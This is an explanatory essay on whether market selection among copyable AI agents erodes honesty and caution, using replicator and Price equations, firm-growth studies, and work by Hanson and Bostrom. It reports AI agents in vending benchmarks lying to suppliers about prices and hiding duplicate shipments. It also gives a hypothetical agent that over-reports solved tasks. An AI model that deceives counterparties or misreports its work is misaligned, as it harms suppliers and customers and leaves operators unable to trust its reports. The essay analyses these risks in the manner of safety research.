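# Market selection among copyable AI agents and the erosion of costly values

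## The question and the argument behind it

In market selection among AI agents, the mix of agents at work changes because firms keep and copy those that earn more and drop the others. Some researchers expect this to erode dispositions that cost money to keep, such as honesty and caution. Whether it would is an open question, and the answer depends as much on markets as on AI.

Suppose a firm that resells drinks and snacks uses two copies of an AI sales agent to buy stock from wholesalers and sell it on. The copies are identical except that one has an extra instruction to mention only offers it really has. When a wholesaler asks too much, the copy without that instruction emails back that a rival has offered the same goods for less, whether or not any rival has. The wholesaler can't quickly check this and sometimes gives in, so by the end of the quarter the copy that bluffs has paid less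 for the same stock. If the firm needs ten agents the next quarter and looks only at the accounts, it will make ten copies of the one that bluffs.

Nobody in this story ordered an agent to lie, and no agent became less honest than it was. The honest version stopped running.

Agents already bluff like this. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which AI models each get $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price. A lie can therefore bring an immediate gain, but much of the dispute is about whether the agent that lies also makes more money over the year.

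### Agents, copies and forks

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that continues text, trained on a very large amount of it. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent also has software that uses the model's output to take actions such as sending an email or placing an order, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it can work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal (such as "make money") through steps that nobody spelled out, change things outside the conversation, and cope with loose instructions.

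An operator, meaning the person or firm that deploys an agent and receives its earnings, can copy several parts of it. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they determine most of what the model can do. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before every task, and it is where the extra sentence about real offers would go. The memory is the notes and records the agent has stored from past work. The tools are the programs it can use, such as an email account or a payment service. Most operators never have the weights. They rent access to a developer's model, so running another copy means sending more requests to the same weights.

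"Copying" can therefore mean several things. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on liability, points out that one can copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. An exact copy duplicates all of an agent's weights, instructions and memory. A fork is a copy that someone changes and then runs as a separate version, so one of the two sales agents is a fork of the other. An agent and all its copies and forks make up a lineage. Even exact copies start to differ once they serve different customers and store different notes.

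Arbel and colleagues also ask when an agent with new weights, a rewritten prompt and fresh memories stops being the same agent. The answer matters a great deal for assigning blame after a crime, but selection can happen whatever the answer is. It requires only that copies behave much like their source and that the more profitable ones multiply.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, observe that an agent's competence can pass to a copy while its account and contract history stay behind. In a small simulation, copied planning skill was applied to the same 64 route-planning tasks under three sets of rules: the copy counted as a new supplier, as capacity that the original owner licensed out, or as a successor that took over its source's standing commitment but not its bank balance. The technical record was identical each time, but the rules changed who owned the copy, who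 owed the work and who got paid. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) draws a similar line between memory and authority, since two copies can hold the same memories while only one has permission to carry on as the continuation. A record of fair dealing is one of the main things that could reward an agent for honesty, and a copy that starts without that record also starts without the reward.

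A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, whatever goes on inside the system. The sales agent is honest in this sense if, over many negotiations, it does not make up quotes, whether or not it has a conscience. A value is costly when, in at least some situations, an agent that has it earns its operator less than an otherwise identical agent without it.

### The argument in five premises

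1. Deployed agents differ in their dispositions. This is false if they all act alike when honesty or caution is at stake.
2. Copying passes dispositions on. This is false if copies act no more like their source than like any other agent.
3. Operators copy the more profitable versions more. This is false if they choose on other grounds, or cannot tell which version earned more.
4. Honesty and caution lower profit. This is false if lying and skipping checks bring in nothing extra, even before anyone finds out.
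5. Nothing offsets the loss. This is false if returning customers, courts, regulators or anyone else make honesty and caution pay their way.

If all five hold, honest and cautious agents become rare.

Premises 1 to 3 state the usual conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. When they hold, the mix of agents will change, but they don't determine which agents become more common. A market in which fair dealing brought customers back would satisfy all three, and honest agents would come to dominate it. Only premises 4 and 5 determine the direction of the change. Both are claims about particular markets, so they may hold in some trades and not in others.

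The conclusion is that costly values become rare rather than disappear, because new forks keep arriving. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each choose a model and a general attitude for their AI assistant, and who tend to imitate peers with better results. The population never settles on a single version and keeps fluctuating around a favoured mix.

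Agents today do vary, as the argument requires, though on a narrow base. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on just three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. But models within one family can differ in honesty. In tests by Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, while GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers. Operators add further variation. As *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes, firms can train a commercial model further on their own data, and anyone can download an "open weight" model and modify it. With so few base models, much of the selection is presumably among prompts and settings, with an occasional switch from one model to another. An operator who switches models because of price also gets all the new model's other dispositions.

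Copyable agents differ most from firms and people in what they inherit. A company that admires a rival's methods has to reconstruct them from outside and usually gets some of them wrong, while an exact copy of an agent starts with all of the original's methods. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls agents "Lamarckian machines", after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life, because new instances can start with whatever an agent has learned and stored. If one agent discovers a bargaining tactic in March, its whole lineage can be using it in April. But a tendency that shows up with one set of customers may not show up with another, even when the weights and the prompt are the same.

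It is easy to see why the most profitable agents would be copied. A popular human contractor runs out of hours, but clients can hire a single successful agent for many jobs at once, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) warns that a large lead in reputation could turn into a monopoly. But operators can select by profit only if they can tell which version earned more. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up businesses and run them in the real world for profit. The fifteen businesses in its listing had made twelve sales between them, ten had made none, and every one showed a loss, from $18 to $503. Ranking these agents by profit would mostly rank them by how little they had spent. An operator who used that ranking to choose which agents to copy would be selecting for luck and low spending, and the agents' honesty would have little effect on the choice.

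The cost of honesty is hard to measure by comparing different models. On the vending test, GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, averaged $15,515. The three models that Andon Labs caught deceiving suppliers averaged $14,428 (GPT-6 Sol), $10,537 (Grok 4.7) and $9,235 (Claude Opus 5.5). These averages prove little about whether honesty pays, because Astra also differs from the others in many other ways, including skill at the task. A reversed ranking would have proved just as little for the same reason. Premise 4 compares an agent with a fork of itself that differs only in honesty.

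Operators, however, choose among whole agents. A model that is both honest and unusually good at its job can spread even though its honesty is a disadvantage, because nobody offers the same skill without the honesty. That protection ends once an operator can get the better model to bluff by adding one line to the prompt. The relevant comparison is then between the agent and its fork.

There is less general evidence on premise 5 than on the other premises. *An Economy of AI Agents* mentions that one type of agent might beat another in competition because consumers prefer it or because it exploits its opponents. Exploitation favours the agent that bluffs, but consumer preference could favour the honest one if consumers can tell the two apart.

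### Three ways to lose a value

Honesty can disappear from a market because dishonest agents replace honest ones, because honest agents adapt by becoming dishonest, or because someone orders them to be dishonest. People often mistake evidence for one of these processes for evidence for another.

The honest sales agent disappeared through replacement, as operators ran fewer copies of it and more of its rival until none was left. Adaptation happens within one agent, when it undergoes further training or acts on notes it has stored. For example, Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which happened without any agent being replaced. In the third route, an operator deletes the sentence about real offers because following it costs money.

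Only replacement is selection in the strict sense. Testing the same agents at the beginning and end of a year would help distinguish the routes. Under replacement, every surviving agent gives the same results both times, and the loss shows only in the count of versions. Under adaptation, the same agent gives different results. An order leaves a changed instruction that can be traced to a date and a person. The routes also need different remedies. A developer who makes an agent's honesty impossible to train away prevents adaptation but doesn't stop operators from choosing another agent.

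*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates replacement almost completely. Each run starts with 20 agents that answer arithmetic problems, with system prompts that are slightly altered copies of one original. Nobody tells the models which market this is, what it rewards, that an agent can go broke, or how well they did, so they have nothing to adapt to. Any shift in the population has to come from which prompts survive and multiply. Undesirable traits still developed, including some that the market did not directly reward. The economist Armen Alchian had argued in 1950 that firms, too, can come to look like profit-seekers just because unprofitable ones fail.

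In practice, the routes reinforce each other. An agent adapts, its operator sees that its results have improved, and copying spreads what the agent learned. Or one operator orders its agents to stop being honest and prospers, so rivals give the same order. The first order was a decision, but its spread through the market is selection among operators' policies.

### From uploads to present agents

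The argument began with "uploads", another kind of copyable mind. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined them as computer models of particular people's brains, accurate enough to act as those people would. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer, perhaps as a loan that the copy will repay from its wages. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, so she keeps agreeing to more copies until income falls to the lowest she would accept. Wages for contract lawyers drop to about that level, many of the earlier lawyers lose their work, and copies of one upload become a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

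Values shift because this copying is selective. Hanson thought Darwinian evolution among ordinary humans is too slow to keep up with a changing world. Uploads multiply as fast as factories can build hardware for them, and a copy resembles its source far more closely than a child resembles a parent. The population would soon consist mostly of copies of the few people willing to work for the lowest wages. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people as the borrowers most likely to repay. In the long run, he expected selection to favour whatever values bring a copy lineage the highest long-term financial return. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and eventually so would those who copy themselves without restraint for its own sake. Spending on "frills" that do not raise productivity would also disappear.

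He predicts that uploads will give up comfort, the fear of ending a copy's life, and perhaps the wish for children, but he does not include honesty among these losses. The essay even contains two reasons why copying might help honest agents. Large families of standardized workers may find it easier to build a reputation, and lenders could refuse any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, so one cheat could leave its whole lineage unable to borrow.

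Nick Bostrom returned in 2004 to values that use up resources, and Dan Hendrycks applied natural selection to AI agents in 2023. An important difference between uploads and present-day AI agents is who decides whether to copy them. Hanson's lawyer decides for herself, so selection favors willingness to be copied. The operator usually decides for an AI agent, so selection favors whatever makes the agent worth running to that operator. Operators can also rewrite an agent's instructions at will, which Hanson did not expect anyone to be able to do with an uploaded brain at first.

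Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the current statement of the problem in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which lists selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents go wrong. They compare gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, to the development of a single organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy to the evolutionary forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. Their term "selection pressure" covers both, so it is broader than selection in the strict sense. They also distinguish it from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. In early 2025 they considered training the most salient pressure on the strongest systems, and thought that replacement of agents after deployment could become more relevant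 later.

They write that evolution plausibly selected for dishonesty, aggression and vengefulness in humans, and that training in competitive settings could select for the same dispositions in AI systems. For example, developers might select agents on their performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's gain is another's loss, or the agents' goals might directly conflict, as when several compete for a limited resource. Ordinary commerce only partly fits this description. Two vending agents at the same location compete for the same customers, but a buyer and a supplier both gain from a sale, and each has some reason to want another one.

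The case study in the same section is also evidence against a simple link between selection pressure and outcome. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of three models play a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but all lose if everyone is. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Claude populations kept cooperating at around 80 to 90 per cent, GPT-4 populations started near 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent. The selection pressure was the same for all three, but the outcome depended on the model. Hammond and colleagues list a related question as still largely unanswered, which is whether agents rewarded for beating others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for doing well in absolute terms.

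## How copying turns profit into numbers

If copies inherit their source's dispositions and operators make more copies of the more profitable versions (premises 2 and 3), those versions make up a growing share of all the agents at work. Economists have looked for the same effect among ordinary firms since 1950. It exists but is weak, partly because firms are bad at copying themselves. AI agents don't have that problem, and simple arithmetic shows how much stronger this makes the effect.

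### The replicator equation

A version's market fitness is the rate at which its running copies multiply in a given market. If 100 copies this quarter become 110 next quarter, its market fitness is 1.10 per quarter. The replicator equation turns market fitness into market share:

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $x_i$ is version $i$'s share of all agents now, $x_i'$ is its share one period later, $w_i$ is its market fitness, and $\bar{w}$ is the average market fitness of all agents. A version can grow in number and still lose share if the total number of agents grows faster. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation to game theory and Schuster and Sigmund later named it, according to *Asymptotically stable matchings and evolutionary dynamics of preference revelation games* (2022).

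Suppose that honest agents grow by 10 per cent a period and dishonest ones by 12 per cent, and that the dishonest ones start as 1 per cent of the population. After one period they are 1.018 per cent, which nobody would notice. But every period multiplies the ratio of dishonest to honest agents by 1.12/1.10, so the ratio climbs from 1:99 to 1:1 in

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.12/1.10)} \approx 255$$

periods. If a period is a quarter, that takes 64 years. If it is a day, it takes less than nine months.

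The wait depends much more on the size of the growth advantage than on the starting share. If dishonest agents start as one in a million, the wait only triples, to 767 periods. If their growth advantage shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.2, the wait grows tenfold, to about 2,530 periods.

The example assumes constant growth rates and enough customers and computing power for every new agent, which can't all hold for long. At these rates, a population of 1,000 agents would grow to about 71 trillion by period 255. Honest agents would keep multiplying even as their share shrank. In a market with room for only 1,000 agents, the shares would be the same as long as the dishonest agents kept their relative advantage, but the number of honest agents would fall from 990 to 500 because each additional dishonest agent would take an honest one's place.

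Constant growth rates are doubtful for another reason, which is that a tactic may pay less as more agents use it. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the continuous-time form of the equation to two kinds of trading behaviour:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,[\pi_R(x) - \pi_N(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the share of the first kind, and the bracket is its fitness advantage over the second. In that model the advantage falls steadily as $x$ rises, so the two kinds can settle into a lasting mixture. Bluffing could work the same way. Suppose a bluffer's advantage is two points when bluffers are rare, and drops by 0.4 points for each additional tenth of the market that bluffs, because suppliers learn to ignore quotes they can't check. The advantage then reaches zero when half the agents bluff, and the market stays there.

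### Imperfect copies and linked traits

The replicator equation assumes that every copy has the same dispositions as its source. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, drops this assumption:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The average level of a trait, $\bar{z}$, can change for two reasons. Agents with more of the trait may leave more copies (the first term), or copies may differ from their sources by some amount $\Delta z$ (the second term). In the example, a dishonest agent scores 1 and an honest one scores 0, so the covariance at the start is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.000198. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.10 gives a rise of 0.018 percentage points in the dishonest share, the same as before.

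The second term shows that a copying error rate of 2 per cent is enough to stop dishonest agents from taking over the market, despite their two-point growth advantage. Suppose one dishonest copy in fifty comes out honest, perhaps because someone tidied up the prompt. Dishonest agents then multiply by 1.12 × 0.98 = 1.0976 per period, slightly less than the honest agents' 1.10, so the dishonest share falls towards zero. If honest copies also turn dishonest at the same rate, the dishonest share settles at about 60 per cent.

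The first term has a less obvious consequence. A trait can spread or decline because it is correlated with fitness, even if it has no effect on fitness. If fitness depends only on some rewarded trait $z_1$, and rises by $\beta$ for each unit of it, then an unrewarded trait $z_2$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z}_2 = \frac{\beta\,\operatorname{Cov}(z_1, z_2)}{\bar{w}}$$

as long as copying is exact. Biologists call $z_2$ a correlated trait. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold gave the standard method for such cases in 1983, which separates the selection acting on a trait directly from the selection that reaches it through other traits.

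For example, suppose there are 100 agents, half of them fast and half slow. Customers pay for speed, so the number of fast agents grows by 12 per cent a period and the number of slow ones by 10 per cent. Forty of the slow agents double-check their work, but only 10 of the fast ones do. Checking costs nothing, and its link with slowness is a coincidence. At the start, half the agents check their work. As slow agents make up less of the total, that share falls towards 20 per cent, even though no operator gains anything by skipping checks. It levels off there because once all the agents are fast, they all grow at the same rate.

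This has happened with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, where a market that charged agents only for the length of their output also reduced their accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent. The link between length and accuracy came from the model, since it was just as strong in a comparison group without a market.

So a value can be lost even if it isn't costly. A value that adds no profit could also spread if it happened to accompany something customers want. Exact copying makes both more likely. Children inherit a mix of two parents' traits, so a useful trait can spread without the others that first came with it. A copied agent takes all its traits from one source, and they stay linked until someone edits the agent to separate them.

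### From Alchian to Nelson and Winter

Alchian argued in 1950 that firms could come to suit their market even if no manager had foresight or understood the market. He compared this to plants growing towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. He treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, innovation as that of mutation, and positive profits as that of natural selection. He also set a low bar for survival, writing that "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

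Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953 to defend economists' assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that a business that acts like a profit maximizer, whatever its reasons, prospers and gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and can survive only with outside money. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian expected selection to favour firms that do better than others, while Friedman expected it to favour firms that do as well as possible.

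If Alchian is right, an honest agent that covers its costs can survive alongside a more profitable liar, whereas if Friedman is right, it eventually can't. Friedman's exception may cover many AI agents, since the loss-making businesses in Andon Labs' listing kept running on somebody else's money.

Friedman's argument has a gap, which the economist Sidney Winter identified in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Profit lets a firm expand, but expansion spreads the behaviour that earned the profit only if the firm keeps behaving that way. If a shop that sets its prices by hunch has a lucky year and opens ten branches, the branches have no consistent pricing rule to copy. Winter therefore tried to identify the conditions under which selection would favour maximizers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, noted that economists still often quoted Friedman's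 argument, while Winter's critique was less well known.

In *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter proposed that routines play the part of genes in firms. A routine is a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices or training staff. Routines persist, so a firm resembles itself from one year to the next, which partly meets Winter's condition. But much of a routine is tacit, meaning that the people who carry it out couldn't write it down in full, so it is hard to copy perfectly, even for the firm that already has it.

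### How strongly markets select among firms

The most direct test is whether better firms grow faster. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, followed 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Among existing firms in the median industry, the shift of jobs from less to more productive firms accounted for 10 per cent of productivity gains in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and minus 1 per cent in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from firms raising their own productivity.

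Dosi and colleagues then tried to predict each firm's sales growth from its productivity. Productivity explained 14 to 19 per cent of the variation in growth, depending on the country, and almost all of that came from recent changes in productivity. Firms that had consistently been more productive than their rivals grew hardly any faster, even though the differences in productivity were large. A British firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

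Profit predicts growth no better. In Italian and French data, Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found that efficient firms earned higher profits for years, but that efficiency and profit both had little connection with growth, so premise 3 barely held for these firms. In Canada, the most productive firms may even grow more slowly than those in the middle. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found that growth in fixed assets first rises with labour productivity and then falls.

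These studies mostly compare firms that are still in business, so they could miss selection through failure. The 2015 data could not distinguish a firm that had closed from one with missing records. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) did look at failure, and found that more productive new American firms were more likely to survive, but relative profitability made no significant difference. Productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of which firms failed.

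Part of the weakness could come from poor measurement. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which mixes up how efficiently a plant works with how much it charges. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue hid part of their advantage, and earlier work had underestimated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival. Operators who rank agents by profit have the same problem, because an agent that negotiates a better price by lying can look identical in the accounts to one that wastes less stock.

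Other evidence makes selection look stronger. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) compared the average American factory in each industry with one about 1.5 times as productive. Among young firms' high-tech plants, the more productive plant's workforce grew 13 percentage points a year faster in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 9 in the 2000s. For older firms, the gaps were 6, 5 and 3 points. Most of these gaps are much bigger than the two points in the example above. They are compatible with the weak results because a real average advantage can still explain little of the variation in growth if luck and other differences between firms have larger effects.

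The advantage also fades. Decker and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of a plant's productivity lead carries over from one year to the next. At 65 per cent, a plant that starts with a 9-point advantage in growth has about 6 points the next year and 4 the year after. Its total expected extra growth is about 26 points, even if its growth never becomes less responsive to productivity with age. These figures illustrate Winter's objection that selection among factories keeps starting over because next year's factory only partly resembles this year's. In the replicator example, the dishonest agents' advantage is small but never fades.

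### What exact copying changes

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that corporations vary and undergo selection but don't replicate. A subsidiary may have none of what made its parent company good, because that depended on particular people. If companies could clone themselves, Branwen argues, one superb firm of fifty years ago would have given rise to every firm in business today. By contrast, a copy of the game-playing program AlphaZero plays as well as the original. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* uses the Price equation to make a similar point. Competition for limited resources isn't enough to produce evolution if offspring resemble their parents too little, and a company can't copy its chief executive to run a spin-off.

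Exact copying meets Winter's condition almost completely. Next quarter, the operator can run as many copies as it wants with the same weights, prompt and memory that earned this quarter's profit. The remaining transmission term comes from edits, new notes and new customers. An agent's behaviour still varies from run to run, but its copies vary in the same way, so this variation adds noise to profits without weakening inheritance.

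Copying is also quick. Decker and colleagues attribute the weaker link between productivity and growth since 2000 to rising "adjustment frictions", meaning whatever makes it costly for a business to change the size of its workforce. An operator who wants ten more agents has no one to recruit or train. But selection is fast only if operators can also tell quickly which version is better. Suppose two versions differ by 2 per cent in average profit, and the standard deviation of a single copy's profit per period is half its average. To detect the difference at twice the standard error, an operator would need about 5,000 copies of each version for one period, or 100 copies of each for 50 periods. A small firm with ten sales agents could not realistically detect this difference. A company that runs many thousands could detect it in a day, if its profits arrive daily.

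The nine-month version of the example therefore fits very large operators whose agents do short tasks with quick results, such as handling refunds. It doesn't fit a firm whose agents negotiate annual contracts, however fast the firm can copy them. Selection can also work without anyone comparing agents, as Alchian saw, because operators with worse agents run out of money. The firm studies measured this same slow process, though better inheritance should make its effects last longer.

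Copying the winners also reduces variety. If every agent is the same, no trait can be correlated with fitness, and the selection term in the Price equation is zero. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 8 of the 10 runs that charged for length ended with every agent descended from one founder, which happened in none of the runs without selection. If customers in such a market later began to pay for a trait that the founder lacked, selection could not favor it until someone wrote a fork that had it. The loss of a version needn't be permanent, as it is for an extinct species, because an operator who kept the honest version's prompt and still has access to the model can run that version again the same day.

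### Copying whole firms

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI could let companies replicate, which Branwen says they can't do. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines companies in which AI systems do all the work, including management. Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, copy a team whose members work well together, or replace all its middle managers with copies of the chief executive. If the whole organization is software, a new firm can inherit its habits, internal knowledge and way of making decisions intact. Companies could therefore copy whichever group has worked best, whether a team or a whole firm.

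Copying a whole firm would make Nelson and Winter's routines exactly heritable, including those nobody can write down. It would also extend premise 2 from agents to organizations, whose honesty may depend on how their parts fit together. Suppose a firm has an honest sales agent, a second agent that reviews its claims, and a manager that listens to the reviewer. A whole-firm copy keeps this arrangement. But it is just as easy to copy the firm without the reviewer, see whether profits rise, and copy whichever version did better. In a human company, removing a compliance department is disruptive and hard to reverse, so few firms would try it as an experiment.

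Patel gives his picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and he is writing about future systems that can do almost any job. A copied firm would also lack much of what makes a real firm profitable because, as with a single agent, its contracts and reputation don't come with the software. A hundred copies of the best caterer in a city would mostly compete with each other, so the profit that justified the copying would shrink as the copies multiplied.

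He also considers an outcome in which selection between firms would largely end. Companies exist partly because dealing with outsiders is costly, and perfect copies would coordinate so easily within a firm that one firm might absorb much of the economy. Like Branwen, he expects such a firm's plans to drift from reality unless profits and losses keep correcting them. The firm might then select among its own departments, giving more money and computing power to those that perform best. Its leaders would choose what counts as performance, so they could reward honesty if they wanted to, and they would face less competitive pressure not to.

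### Few models, soon replaced

The argument so far depends on selection having enough variety and enough time to work, but there are reasons to doubt both. Few base models are in use, so agents' weights vary little. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a new model's dispositions come mainly from its training, regardless of how the market had shaped the old one.

Suppose that a new model replaces the old one every six months and erases the effects of selection. In the example, dishonest agents start at 1 per cent and grow two points faster per period than honest ones. Before the reset, they reach 1.04 per cent with quarterly periods, 1.6 per cent with weekly periods and about 21 per cent with daily periods. For most operators, then, the reset would come before a two-point advantage mattered, though the advantage could still matter for the fastest. A ten-point advantage would take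 dishonest agents to nearly 9 per cent in the same six months with weekly periods, and to almost the whole market with daily periods.

However, having few models doesn't always protect honesty. When three model families dominate, one developer's decision can make a large part of the market more or less honest at once, without any gradual selection. Operators can also still vary prompts as much as before, so they can make dishonest forks of any model that follows an instruction to bluff.

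The reset is also incomplete, because an operator that moves to a new model normally keeps its prompts, its agents' stored notes and its own rules about which results to reward. Selection on these continues even though selection on weights may start again every six months. An instruction to bluff can pass from one model to the next for years, as long as each new model follows it.

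## Which values cost anything, and when

Many of the things people want from an AI agent plainly don't lower profit, because the operator wants them too. An agent that answers correctly and leaves the company's files intact earns more than one that doesn't. Premise 4, that honesty and caution lower profit, is false in these cases. Whether a disposition lowers profit depends largely on who benefits from it and how soon.

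| Who benefits | Example | Effect on the operator's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Admitting that a task failed | Raises them, if the operator would otherwise find out too late |
| The customer, at once | Giving a clear and correct answer | Raises them, because customers pay for it |
| The customer, too late to notice | Double-checking a tax return that the authorities may audit in three years | Lowers them until the errors come to light |
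| Third parties | Not making up a rival offer to get a lower price | Lowers them, unless the third party can hit back |
| Nobody in the market | Turning down profitable work for the sake of wild animals or future generations | Lowers them |

Third parties here are all those who neither run the agent nor pay for its services, so they include suppliers.

Even a disposition that benefits the operator can lose out if the benefit is hard to see. Suppose two support agents each solve 80 customer problems out of 100. One reports 80 and the other reports 100. An operator who looks only at the reports will copy the second agent, although truthful reports are more useful to the operator.

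Delay has a similar effect because selection continues while errors stay hidden. Suppose half of all tax agents skip their final check, and their number grows by 20 per cent a quarter while the number of careful agents grows by 10 per cent. By the time the first audits arrive three years later, 74 per cent of the agents skip the check. Some firms that ran careful agents may have closed by then.

### Four hard cases

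An agent that refuses to lie to a supplier can still seek a discount by asking for one, collecting real quotes from other suppliers, or keeping quiet about what it pays now. Its honesty therefore costs only the difference between what a lie would save and what the best truthful tactic saves.

Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases of $100 each from wholesalers. In 80 of them a lie would gain nothing, because the agent already has a real rival offer or the wholesaler won't lower its price. In the other 20, a made-up rival quote would save $35 and honest haggling would save $20. Honesty then costs 20 × $15, or $300. That is 3 per cent of what the agent spends, but if the honest agent makes a profit of $2,000, a copy that bluffs makes $2,300. When margins are thin, an occasional small lie can raise profit a lot, at least until it damages the liar's reputation.

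Stopping to check work can lose the operator money even when the check is worthwhile overall. Suppose a check costs the operator $1 in computing and delay, and catches an error in 2 per cent of jobs. Each error would cost the operator $30 in refunds and the customer another $100. On average, the check saves the operator 60 cents per job and the customer $2, so it is worth $2.60 in total, but the operator loses 40 cents. If the operator had to cover the customer's losses, the same check would earn it $1.60 per job. Caution can therefore be costly or profitable depending on who pays for mistakes, and the stakes are higher if many copies can make the same mistake at once.

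An agent that refuses an illegal order might save its operator from prosecution, but an operator who knowingly gives such an order has usually decided to take that risk and will replace the agent. Operators who never give illegal orders don't find out whether their agents would refuse one, so the disposition to refuse doesn't affect their profits, and selection doesn't act on it directly. In a market of mostly law-abiding firms, most agents could therefore keep this disposition indefinitely. Forks without it would collect at the few firms that want them, where a refusal would do the most good.

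Most agents today have no earnings to give away, because the money they make belongs to their operators. An agent that donated it without permission would be stealing. But operators can give to charity, and future agents might own property. Whether a gift puts the giver at a disadvantage depends on how the giver would otherwise have used the money. A donation slows a firm's growth if the owners would have spent the money on running more agents, but not if they would have spent it on a yacht.

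### Constraints and ultimate aims

An owner who wants to help the poor can postpone giving, reinvest every dollar for twenty years, and then give away a much larger sum. An agent negotiating with a wholesaler can't postpone honesty in the same way, because it has to decide during the negotiation whether to lie.

Honesty, caution and a refusal to commit crimes constrain how an agent makes money, and they cost it profit whenever the most profitable method is one they rule out. An ultimate aim is what the agent wants the money for. Two agents with very different ultimate aims can behave identically while both are trying to get richer, and when they do, market selection favors neither.

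This distinction matters for the best-known pessimistic argument, which is about agents that don't wait. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines a population of uploads and AI systems that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some, which he calls "eudaemonic" agents, spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as humour, love, art and conversation. Others do only what helps them multiply. They might hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, talking and eventually deciding, until nothing conscious is left. Or they might stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Agents that insist on doing their own thinking would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and would lose ground to more efficient competitors.

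Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. He considers both disastrous because the other agents use up resources that could have served something worthwhile. The difference matters more for honesty among AI agents, because if honest agents remain a small but stable group, anyone who wants one can still hire one.

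One might expect the eudaemonic agents to protect themselves by investing some of their money and spending the rest on what they value, as people do now. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

- More productive agents might rob them, openly or by bending the law.
- Their own values, or those of their descendants, might change over time, with more agents losing eudaemonic values than gaining them.
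- Many agents might want eudaemonic life to continue but leave it to others to pay for it.

He also considers whether costly habits could survive as signals, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. He doubts it, because an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources. He proposes taxing the ruthless way of life and subsidizing the eudaemonic one. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a "singleton" could keep it up, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a stable alliance.

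### Whether good aims can wait

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that patient altruists have the same reason to invest as anyone else. He imagined two civilizations racing to settle the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to settle.

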